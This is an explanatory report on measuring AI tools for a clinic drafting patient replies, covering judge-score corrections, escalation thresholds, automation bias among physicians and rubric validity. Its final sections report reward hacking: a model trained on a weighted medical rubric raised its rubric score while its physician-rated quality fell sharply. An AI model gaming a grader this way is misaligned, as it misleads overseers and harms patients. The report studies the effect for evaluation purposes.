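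Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, or PPI. A refined version multiplies the adjustment in brackets by a weight, which depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the doctors'. Here the best weight is about 0.73, which gives an approval rate of 69.3% and makes the estimate about as precise as one from 160 drafts reviewed by doctors alone. The weight matters more if the judge is poor. If its scores were unrelated to the doctors', the full adjustment would only add noise, and the best weight would be zero.

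Kim reaches much the same correction through doubly robust estimation, which statisticians developed for missing data. For the average score, it is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m_i+\frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i}(y_i-m_i)\right]$$

Here $m_i$ is a prediction of the doctors' score from the judge's, $\delta_i$ is 1 if the doctors read draft $i$ and 0 if they didn't, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the clinic selects it for reading. The estimate is valid if either the predictions or the chances are right, hence the name. The clinic sets the chances, so it knows them, and the estimate is valid even if the judge is inaccurate. If every draft has the same chance, $n/N$, and the judge's score serves as the prediction, this becomes the earlier formula. The clinic could also have doctors read half the drafts about blood thinners and one in 20 of the rest. Each draft they read from the rest would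 then count 20 times in the correction.

Both methods fail if the doctors choose which drafts to read, or skip some that the clinic selected. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with simulated and partly simulated ratings. When the chance of getting a rating depended on the content or the rater, PPI's intervals often missed the true average. Their method estimates those chances from the data and reweights the ratings, and its intervals stayed reliable under larger distortions than PPI's did. It still needs data on whatever made people skip outputs, so making sure that doctors read every draft in the sample is easier.

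The clinic also can't use the same drafts to improve the judge and to correct for its errors. If staff rewrite the judge's instructions until it matches the doctors on 100 drafts, those drafts will make the judge look more accurate than it is. A correction calculated for one tool doesn't apply to another, because the judge may overrate one and underrate the other.

Another approach treats the judge like an imperfect medical test. In the table, the judge approves 97% of the good drafts (68 of 70) and 43% of the bad ones (13 of 30). If a share $p$ of all drafts is good, it should approve $0.97p + 0.43(1-p)$ of them. Setting this equal to 80% gives $p$ = 68%, close to the 69% from PPI. This approach can help when a new set of drafts has a different mix of good and bad, but only if the judge's two error rates stay the same. The estimate becomes very unstable if the judge approves good and bad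 drafts at similar rates.

### How many expert ratings are enough

Kim turns the correction into a planning tool. Let $n^*$ be the number of expert ratings that would give the precision the clinic wants without a judge, $\sigma^2$ the variance of those ratings, and $\rho^2$ the share of that variance that the judge's scores explain. If doctors read a random share $\pi = n/N$ of the judged drafts, the corrected average is precise enough when

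$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n^*}\approx\frac1N\left[\sigma^2+\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the variance if doctors had read all $N$ drafts. The second is the penalty for relying on the judge for the rest, and it shrinks as the judge gets better. Solving for the number of expert ratings gives

$$n=\frac{1-\rho^2}{1/n^*-\rho^2/N}$$

In Kim's main example, an investigator needs the precision of 200 expert ratings and has a judge that explains 70% of the variance. With 2,000 judged outputs, 65 expert ratings are enough. However many outputs the judge scores, the number can't fall below $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, which is 60. The formula gives these numbers for other judges:

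| Variance the judge explains | 400 outputs judged | 2,000 outputs judged | No limit on judged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 178 | 164 | 160 |
| 40% | 150 | 125 | 120 |
| 70% | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 90% | 37 | 22 | 20 |

The clinic's judge in the earlier example explains about 40% of the variance, so it would cut the number of drafts doctors must read from 200 to 125. The budget would fall by an even smaller proportion. The table below assumes that the doctors also grade 50 separate drafts for tuning the judge, and that the judge applies ten criteria to each draft at a tenth of a cent per criterion.

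| | No judge | Judge explains 40% | Judge explains 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doctors read the drafts | $6,000 | $3,750 | $1,950 |
| A third doctor settles disagreements | $600 | $375 | $195 |
| Training | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Recruitment and coordination | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Drafts for tuning the judge | – | $1,650 | $1,650 |
| Judging 2,000 drafts | – | $20 | $20 |
| **Total** | **$8,800** | **$7,995** | **$6,015** |

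The weaker judge saves only 9% in the first study, which might not cover the cost of having an engineer set it up. It saves more in later studies if the clinic keeps the same judge and doctors. Testing another tool then costs $6,600 without a judge, $4,145 with the weaker one and $2,165 with the stronger one.

These savings also depend on having plenty of extra tasks. A clinic can easily collect 2,000 messages, but a test like GDPval is harder to expand because each of its tasks comes from hours of professional work and went through about five rounds of human review.

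Kim calculated these numbers from the formula, not from a trial with real ratings, and the formula needs a pilot study to estimate $\rho^2$. If the pilot estimate is 70% but the true value is 50%, 65 expert ratings will be only as precise as 126, not 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low estimate. The framework also assumes the experts' ratings are correct, so if the doctors share a mistake, the corrected average will include it.

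Having experts read more of the outputs that the judge predicts badly helps surprisingly little. Kim considers outputs split into two groups, where the judge explains 80% of the variance in one and 10% in the other. The best uneven allocation saved at most 12.9% of the expert ratings. With 60% and 30%, it saved barely 2%. The gain is small because the best share to read in each group is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, and the square root reduces the differences between groups.

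A bad allocation can double the number of expert ratings needed. In another of Kim's examples, with two groups of 500 outputs, the best plan needs 94 ratings, and by the same formula an even split needs about 101. A plan that assigns 150 ratings to the group where the judge is already good and 45 to the other needs 195. A clinic that isn't sure where its judge is weak should therefore sample evenly.

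### The limit on savings

A judge that is no better at a task than the tool it grades can at most halve the number of expert ratings needed. Dorner and colleagues prove this for any method that uses the judge's yes/no scores and gives an unbiased average. Suppose doctors would approve 90 of a tool's 100 drafts, and a judge rejects all ten bad drafts but also ten good ones. It agrees with the doctors 90% of the time, but half the drafts it rejects are good. Its scores explain only 44% of the variance in the doctors' verdicts, so combining them with the doctors' ratings gives at most the precision of 1.8 times as many doctors' ratings.

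If the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the tool succeeds, $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5, so by Kim's formula the experts must still provide at least half of the ratings. The proof assumes that experts give yes/no verdicts on a simple random sample. Dorner and colleagues show that PPI has a similar limit when the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts.

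The most important assumption behind the limit is that judging an output is about as hard as producing it. This may not hold if the judge can see the correct answer or was trained specifically to judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the tool, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. The limit also doesn't apply when a strong model judges a weak one, but a clinic that wants to test the newest model will often have no stronger model to judge it.

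Savings are often below the limit even when the judge is better than the tool. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible savings on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies. With yes/no scores, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit doesn't apply to the clinic's judge, because the judge agrees with doctors on 85% of drafts and the tool gets only 70% right, but the judge still makes 100 expert ratings worth only 160.

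GDPval's grader would probably save even less. If wins and losses are equally common and the grader's mistakes go equally in both directions, 66% agreement means a correlation of 0.32 with an expert's verdict, so the grader's verdicts explain only 10% of the variance in the expert's. The grader could then replace at most a tenth of the expert comparisons. This rough calculation ignores ties, but it shows that a grader may agree with experts almost as often as they agree with each other and still replace little of their work. By the same calculation, one expert's verdict explains only 18% of the variance in another's.

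### Tests of the correction

In the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, a judge that explained 40% of the variance multiplied the effective size of the expert sample by 1.57 on average, and one that explained 60% multiplied it by about 2.3. A judge that explained 20% increased it by as little as 6%. The paper therefore suggests aiming for at least 40% and dropping the judge if it explains less than 20%. It also recommends at least 30 expert ratings for each tool, because PPI can perform poorly with very few.

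The correction also helps less when experts have already rated many outputs. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) studied nearly 600,000 human-graded steps from solutions to maths problems. GPT-5-mini was too strict as a judge, especially on calculations, where its acceptance rate was 14.6 percentage points lower than the human graders'. *LUCID* used a doubly robust method to estimate which features of a step were linked to mistakes. With 200 expert labels, the typical error of these estimates was about a seventh of that from expert labels alone. With more than about 1,000, expert labels alone did just as well.

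The large gain with 200 labels may come partly from a weak comparison. About 91% of the steps were sound, so a sample of 200 would contain only about 17 unsound ones, very few for an analysis with nine features. Before any correction, GPT-5-mini matched the human verdict on 79.0% of the test steps, fewer than the 91.6% it would have matched by calling every step sound. Its scores were still useful because it caught some of the mistakes, which a judge that approves everything would miss.

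Murugaboopathy and colleagues also told the judge about its bias, for example that it was about eight points too strict overall. After one round of regrading, the gap between its acceptance rate and the experts' fell from 7.8 points to 0.9. The judge became less strict but no better at telling sound steps from unsound ones when both kinds counted equally. A clinic that only wants a tool's average can remove the bias using its expert sample, so this feedback is more useful to a clinic that plans to rely on individual verdicts.

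Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, report much larger gains. They combined judges' scores with signals such as a model's stated confidence and disagreement between judges, and estimated accuracy separately for groups of questions, such as those of similar difficulty. Across eight benchmarks, their method was 2.73 to 11.03 times as efficient. By their formula, an 11-fold gain requires signals that explain over 90% of the variance. That is plausible for some school maths and multiple-choice questions with known answers, but unlikely for a clinic's advice to patients.

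Even a judge this good would do little to help the clinic measure rare, dangerous mistakes. A random sample of 65 drafts may well contain none, so the correction can't account for any that the judge misses. To find them, the clinic has to send doctors the drafts most likely to be dangerous as well as the random sample.

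## Choosing which outputs a person reviews

Once the clinic starts using its tool, it has to decide which drafts a doctor reads before they reach patients. If doctors read every draft, the tool may save them no time, and if they read none, patients receive all its mistakes. Escalation is a compromise in which software releases the drafts that look safe and sends the rest to a person. It fails if either the software or the person approves bad drafts.

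### From a confidence score to a threshold

First, the software gives each draft a confidence score. This can be the model's own stated probability, a rating from a model judge, or the share of several judges that approve. The clinic then takes drafts that doctors have already graded and works out what each possible threshold would have let through. For 400 drafts, the results might be:

| Threshold | Released automatically | Wrong among those released |
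|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 160 (40%) | 2 (1%) |
| 0.7 | 280 (70%) | 14 (5%) |
| 0.5 | 360 (90%) | 36 (10%) |

The clinic picks a threshold, and the software sends out every draft that scores above it. A doctor reads the others and approves, corrects or discards them. The clinic keeps the corrections and uses them to retrain the model or reset the threshold.

A lower threshold saves reading time but lets out more mistakes, and the averages in the last column understate how quickly the error rate rises among the extra drafts. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 releases another 120 drafts, of which 12 (10%) are wrong. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 releases 80 more, of which 22 (27.5%) are wrong. The clinic should look at the error rate of the extra drafts when it decides whether to release them.

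The corrections come only from drafts below the threshold, so nobody finds out about mistakes in high-confidence drafts. A doctor should therefore also read a small random sample of the released drafts.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let $C$ be the cost of a review, for example $20 for eight minutes of a doctor's time. The review prevents a loss $L$ only if the draft is harmful, which has probability $p$, and the doctor notices, which has probability $r$. It therefore pays when

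$$p\,L\,r > C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{L\,r}$$

If a harmful reply costs $2,000 and doctors catch 80% of them, the threshold is 20 / (2,000 × 0.8) = 1.25%, or one draft in 80. For a question about opening hours, where a mistake might cost $20, the formula gives 125%, so a review is never worthwhile. Doctors can also spoil good drafts. If they spoil 5% of those they read, at a cost of $50 each, the threshold for the $2,000 case rises to about 1.4%.

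The formula needs well-calibrated probabilities, and few confidence scores are accurate enough to separate a 1% risk from a 2% risk. But $p \times r$ is the share of reviewed drafts in which doctors catch something harmful, and the clinic can measure that directly. It can start with the riskiest drafts and work down the list until doctors catch fewer than one harmful draft per 100, which is the threshold $C/L$. However, careless doctors catch less, which makes review look like a waste of money, so a clinic that finds few harmful drafts has to check whether few exist or doctors are missing them.

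Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are harmful. The software sends 200 drafts to doctors, including 40 of the harmful ones, and releases the other ten harmful drafts to patients. The doctors catch 80% of the 40, or 32, and miss eight, so 18 harmful drafts reach patients in total. If doctors read all 1,000 drafts and still caught 80% of the harmful ones, only ten would reach patients, but the doctors would have to read five times as many drafts.

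| | Drafts reviewed | Harmful drafts sent | Cost of review | Cost of harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 50 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Escalation | 200 | 18 | $4,000 | $36,000 | $40,000 |
| Full review | 1,000 | 10 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Escalation and full review cost the same here because ten of the 800 released drafts are harmful, which is exactly 1.25%. However, eight more patients receive a harmful reply under escalation than under full review. If a harmful reply cost $10,000 instead, full review would be much cheaper.

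The comparison also assumes that doctors stay equally alert with five times as much to read. If their catch rate fell below 64%, full review would let through more harmful drafts than escalation does. The ten drafts the software missed may also be subtle, and doctors would then miss most of them too. In either case, full review would catch fewer harmful drafts than the table suggests.

### An exam grader that defers to teachers

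In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) at Stockholm University built a system with all of these steps for marking short exam answers. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to assign a probability to every possible grade, then calibrated the probabilities on a separate set of answers. The model's mark is the grade with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The system keeps the mark if the confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise a teacher marks the answer. The researchers retrain the model on the teacher's corrections, mixed with similar older answers so that retraining doesn't erase what it learned earlier.

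The researchers trained and tested the system on 4,031 answers from a data-mining course, 10,804 from primary-school science and 5,798 from engineering courses, using most of the answers for training. The table reports agreement as weighted kappa with squared penalties, and the researchers treat 0.80 as expert level.

| Test | Marked automatically | Agreement with human grades |
|---|---|---|
| Data mining | 35% | 0.88 |
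| School science, first round after corrections | 36% | 0.76 |
| School science, second round | 43% | 0.41 |
| School science, third round | 48% | 0.72 |
| Engineering, threshold 0.5 | 90% | 0.67 |
| Engineering, threshold 0.8 | 45% | 0.84 |

The trade-off between automatic marking and agreement is clearest in the engineering results, where raising the threshold halved the share of answers marked automatically but brought agreement above 0.80. The paper's abstract claims expert-level marking of 35% to 65% of answers across all three datasets, but agreement on the school science dataset never reached 0.80.

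In the data-mining test, the confidence score picked out the answers that needed a teacher. The system rejected 85 of 131 answers, and the model's mark was wrong for 81% of those. Of the 46 answers it accepted, about 11% had marks more than one point away from the teacher's, on scales of up to ten points. Weighted kappa can still be high in this case, because it gives credit for near misses. The threshold was only 0.4, so the system accepted marks even when the confidence score implied they were more likely wrong than right.

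The evidence that corrections improve the model is weaker. In the first data-mining round, the system accepted 97.7% of 130 answers, so the teacher corrected only about three. After retraining, it accepted just 35%, and agreement on accepted answers rose from 0.46 to 0.88. The system probably improved mostly by accepting answers more selectively, since three corrections are unlikely to have taught the model much about data mining. Agreement on all answers to familiar questions barely changed (from 0.71 to 0.72), although it rose from 0.37 to 0.47 on new questions.

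The researchers simulated the teacher by using the existing grades as corrections, so the simulated teacher never got tired or deferred to the model. They also readjusted the confidence scores after each round using accepted answers. In a real exam nobody would have marked those answers, so a school would need a teacher to mark a sample of them.

### Split votes among cheap judges

Disagreement between model judges can replace a confidence score as the warning that a person should review an output. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three inexpensive open models a competition problem, a correct solution and a proof to grade. Human experts had scored each proof from 0 to 7, and Grayzel counted a 6 or 7 as a pass. On one benchmark, ProofBench, the experts passed 94 of 435 proofs. Precision is the share of the judges' passes that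 the experts also passed, and recall is the share of the experts' passes that the judges found. The counts in the table are calculated from these figures.

| Rule | Right passes | Wrong passes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two judges pass the proof | 77 | 21 | 0.786 | 0.819 |
| All three pass it | 55 | 7 | 0.887 | 0.585 |

Requiring all three judges to agree removed two thirds of the wrong passes but also 22 right ones. That is a serious loss if the rejected proofs are discarded, but a much smaller one if a person reads them. Only 36 proofs had exactly two judges in favour, 22 of them good and 14 bad. If a mathematician read those 36 and judged them all correctly, precision would rise to 0.92 and recall would stay at 0.819, with 8% of the work of reading every proof. Grayzel didn't test this, and real mathematicians would make some mistakes.

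The same tradeoff appeared on a larger set of 1,000 proofs, where requiring unanimity instead of a majority raised precision from 0.744 to 0.855 but lowered recall from 0.912 to 0.777. Neither rule was clearly better overall. Grayzel had predicted that unanimity would do better on 600 proofs set aside as a check, but the two rules tied. For the clinic, the choice depends on which mistake is worse. If a draft could hurt someone, a single objection should be enough to send it to a doctor.

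Unanimous judges can still be wrong. On the larger set, they unanimously passed 45 proofs that the experts had failed, about one in seven of their unanimous passes. The experts had given 32 of those 45 a score of 4 or 5. The instructions allowed the judges to give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had no way to mark a proof as mostly right with a serious gap. With a finer scale, some of these borderline proofs might have gone to a person for review.

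The three judges together cost $1.73 per 200 proofs, compared with $32.45 for Claude Opus 4.7, which agreed with the experts about as often. But the best single judge on the larger set was the worst on ProofBench, and vice versa, so a clinic that has tested its judges on questions about medicines can't assume the same ones will do well on questions about test results.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

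A threshold may look safe on a few hundred graded drafts only by chance. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) accounts for this with a statistical guarantee. Its judges predict which of two outputs people would prefer, but the method works for any verdict that graders can check.

The method starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the judge disagreed with people on the graded examples above the threshold, and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. It stops before this limit exceeds the rate the user will accept.

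Suppose the clinic will accept 10% disagreement and wants to be 90% sure of staying below it. At a threshold of 0.9, the judge disagrees with doctors on 5 of 100 drafts. If the true rate were 9.1%, five or fewer disagreements would occur only 10% of the time. That makes 9.1% the upper limit, which is below 10%, so the threshold passes. At 0.8, the judge disagrees on 12 of 150 drafts, or 8%, but the upper limit is nearly 12%, so the clinic stays at 0.9.

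Jung and colleagues tested methods with and without this extra caution on 1,000 random splits of a set of summaries, aiming for 90% agreement with people. When they chose the lowest threshold that met the target on the graded examples, GPT-4 met it on new ones in only 47.5% of the splits. When they used the upper limit and had cheaper models judge first, passing difficult cases to GPT-4, the system met the target in 90.8% of the splits. Both methods judged about 56% of the summaries.

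They also tested what happens when the graded examples come from different chatbots than the outputs the judge later sees. The guarantee doesn't cover this, but the method still met its target in at least 90% of the splits. The share it could judge fell steeply as the target rose:

| Target agreement with people | Judged automatically |
|---|---|
| 75% | 91% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 85% | 55% |
| 90% | 32% |

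These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones could probably judge more at each level. But with any model, the guarantee assumes that the graded examples are a random sample of the same kind of cases the judge will later see. A new drug, a new patient group or an update to the tool can break this assumption. The test with different chatbots is reassuring, but the users' questions still came from the same source.

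The guarantee also covers only the average of all released outputs, so the error rate on medicines can still be high, just as it can be when calibration is good on average. It guarantees agreement with people, who may be wrong. And guaranteeing the low error rates a clinic would want takes many graded drafts. To be 90% sure that no more than 1% of released drafts are wrong, the clinic needs 230 graded drafts above the threshold with no errors.

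Escalated cases also tend to be hard for people. In a check on chatbot answers, an average of 90% of human raters agreed with the majority on the cases the judges decided, compared with 82% on the cases the judges escalated. A second doctor might therefore disagree with the first on many of the drafts that are escalated.

### How often reviewers catch mistakes

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that doctors catch 80% of harmful drafts. The true figure can be much lower because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one should reject it.

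*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group saw correct advice, while the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted the advice.

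Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The first group's advice contained errors in three of the six cases, so if the advice on the other three had the same effect in both groups, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared.

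Automation bias may not explain all of this loss. The comparison group had correct advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap may reflect how much the correct advice helped that group. The trial shows that physicians did worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether they would have done better without AI.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

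But a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, and the physicians did this poorly. According to the counts that Chanda and colleagues report, the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 44 of these, the physician's first and final answers were both wrong. In the other 48, the physician was right at first but kept the right answer in only 31. The physicians were therefore right in 48 of the 92 decisions before they saw the AI's answer, and in only 31 (34%) afterward.

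In the clinic's example, a catch rate of 34% instead of 80% would mean that about 36 harmful drafts get through with escalation, rather than 18, and the break-even risk for a review would rise from 1.25% to 2.9%. These were exam-style questions that physicians often got wrong on their own, so doctors might be better at spotting dangerous advice about ibuprofen, but 80% still looks optimistic for any clinic that hasn't measured its catch rate.

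Physicians were less likely to keep their own right answer when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one. When they thought at least one source did, 8 of 23 kept their answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. These groups are small, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder in other ways. Still, a clinic that adds citations to help its doctors check drafts may also make some wrong drafts more convincing.

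Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right on the first ten scans, to build trust, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

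In *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong AI advice led medical experts to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments of tissue samples, or about 7%. This isn't comparable with the skin study, where 17 of 48 physicians gave up a right answer, because the 560 include all the assessments where the AI was right. The 7% therefore doesn't measure what share of the AI's mistakes doctors accept, which is what a clinic needs to know.

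Telling doctors to distrust the AI isn't a good answer either. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who rejected the AI's recommendation were right in only 33 of 104 cases, while those who accepted it were right in 379 of 395. Deferring to an AI that is usually right is sensible most of the time, so doctors need a reason to suspect the particular drafts that are likely to be wrong.

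*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a signal in a randomised trial with 72 physicians, who diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which of the two cues helped. For the clinic, it suggests showing doctors the score that led the software to escalate a draft, instead of just putting the draft in a queue.

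Explanations are less promising. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the advice didn't remove the effect. Having doctors form their own view first doesn't fully solve the problem, because many physicians in the skin study still changed right answers after doing so.

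The clinic can measure its own catch rate by slipping drafts with known errors into the doctors' queue and removing them before they reach a patient. If doctors catch 40 of 50, the 95% interval for the catch rate is roughly 67% to 89%. This puts the threshold for review between 1.1% and 1.5%, which is precise enough for planning. The planted errors should include omissions, or the measured rate will be too high.

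### A second radiologist for the riskiest scans

The most encouraging evidence for letting AI decide how much human review each case gets comes from breast cancer screening. Sweden's MASAI trial included more than 100,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest.

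This reduced the number of readings by about 44%. Screening detected more cancers in the group with AI, about 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. Detecting more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have caused harm, so the later follow-up is important. It found that cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those radiologists had missed, were no more common with AI (about 1.6 per 1,000 women compared with 1.8).

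MASAI doesn't show that a clinic can release drafts unread. A radiologist looked at every scan, and the score determined only whether a second radiologist did too. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas of the riskier scans, so the extra cancers they found may be due more to those marks than to the allocation of readers. The AI had also been built for this one task, and follow-up reveals many of the mistakes made on it, whereas a patient who gets bad advice about a painkiller may never tell the clinic.

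The trial also gives context for the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which the simulated product was wrong on 30% of the later scans. Automation bias does damage only when the AI is wrong, so an accurate system can improve results even if the people using it rarely catch its mistakes. But the clinic can't then rely on its doctors to catch the remaining errors.

### Human oversight in EU law

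Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

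These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Whether a tool that drafts replies to patients counts as high-risk depends on what its maker intends it to do.

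Knowing that AI makes mistakes is a weak safeguard on its own. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and its errors, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The power to override a system also does little if the overseer doesn't notice the mistake. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a clinic could train its doctors, give them a button to reject drafts, and still not know how many harmful drafts they approve.

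## Validating a framework and setting its pass mark

Besides measuring how many errors its doctors catch, a clinic must check whether the scores it uses to choose a tool measure what it thinks they measure, and set the minimum score a tool needs to pass.

### An argument for one use of a score

Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) treats validity as a feature of what people conclude from a score or do with it, not of the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this idea to machine learning. The evaluator states exactly what conclusion the scores should support and the conditions under which it would follow, then looks for evidence that those conditions hold.

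The evidence therefore has to fit how the scores will be used. For example, a model judge that scores every draft five points too high can still rank tools, but the clinic can't use its scores to release every draft above 80.

Testing experts disagree about how much the word "validity" should cover. Shepard (2016) defends the definition in the American testing profession's standards, which covers both what a score means and its proposed use. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that these are separate matters. A rubric might measure the quality of drafts perfectly while the tool isn't worth using because it saves doctors no time. Whichever definition it prefers, the clinic has to establish both whether the rubric measures quality and whether the tool is worth using.

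*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which slightly under half of the benchmarks had no reported validation, neither a stated rationale nor data.

### Repeat gradings and missing criteria

The easiest check is whether the same outputs get the same scores when they are graded again. The clinic needs about 50 drafts for this. Each doctor grades them twice without seeing the earlier scores, or the model judge grades them on separate runs. The check fails if scores change between gradings by as much as the difference the clinic wants to detect.

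Passing a repeatability test proves little, because a grader can repeat the same mistake. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce a score reliably while missing part of what it should measure. Scores can also agree because they are all at the maximum. In an experiment in *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model wrote eight answers to each prompt. At one stage of training, all eight earned full marks for 41.2% of the prompts, so the scores on those prompts couldn't show which answer was best.

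The next check is whether the criteria cover what matters, so the clinic needs a list of what goes wrong in practice. Doctors could write down in their own words why they rejected 50 drafts, and a colleague could match each reason to a criterion. If 15 reasons match no criterion, the rubric misses nearly a third of the problems. Designers tend to leave out whatever is hard to score. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a test of AI agents' tool use, which might count only successful calls to other software because a program can check those.

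It is much easier to list what a reply should mention than every way it can be wrong, so rubrics typically give little weight to correctness or to things a reply should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a model classify 12,956 criteria from rubrics for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about being correct or avoiding something carried 8.6%.

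### Outcomes outside the test

To see whether scores predict anything outside the test, the evaluator needs a later outcome for the same outputs. METR did this by asking maintainers whether they would merge code that had passed its tests. The clinic could record how much a doctor has to correct in each draft. If high-scoring drafts need as many corrections as low-scoring ones, the score isn't measuring what doctors care about.

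However, the clinic can easily underestimate the relationship between scores and outcomes if it collects outcomes only for drafts that scored well, because those drafts differ less from one another in score. If scores and outcomes are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 across all drafts, the correlation among the top-scoring half would be only about 0.33. Doctors should therefore also correct a random sample of low-scoring drafts.

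When there is no outcome to check a test against, evaluators can compare it with other tests. Its results should agree with those of tests of related abilities and differ from those of tests of unrelated ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models, but concedes that few if any benchmarks have been validated this way. A new benchmark may therefore agree with an old one because both are wrong. Outsiders need the scores on every item to run many of these checks, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing them.

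### Planted errors and irrelevant changes

A more direct check compares the scores of paired outputs that differ in one known way. A planted error should lower the score, and a change that doesn't matter, such as a paraphrase, should leave it unchanged.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports such a test on a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table gives the average change in score, in points out of 100, for an ordinary weighted rubric and for a version that the paper proposes:

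| Change to the answer | Weighted rubric | Grouped rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | about +1 | about +1 |
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

The weighted rubric fails badly. Deleting the most important advice changed the score no more than a harmless paraphrase did, but mentioning one more item raised it by 7.3 points. An answer that dropped the key advice and added a medical term would therefore score higher than the original.

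The grouped rubric has the same requirements but sorts its criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The needless test therefore loses the answer many points. But omitting the key advice still loses only 2.2 points, so a clinic would probably want a veto as well.

### When a model learns the rubric

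A rubric can pass all these checks on today's tools and fail on the next version, especially if the developer trains the model to raise its rubric score. The clinic therefore needs fresh expert ratings for each new model. If the model's rubric score rises and the experts' ratings don't, the earlier validation no longer applies.

This happened in the main experiment of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Training a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on a weighted medical rubric raised its score on similar criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in text.

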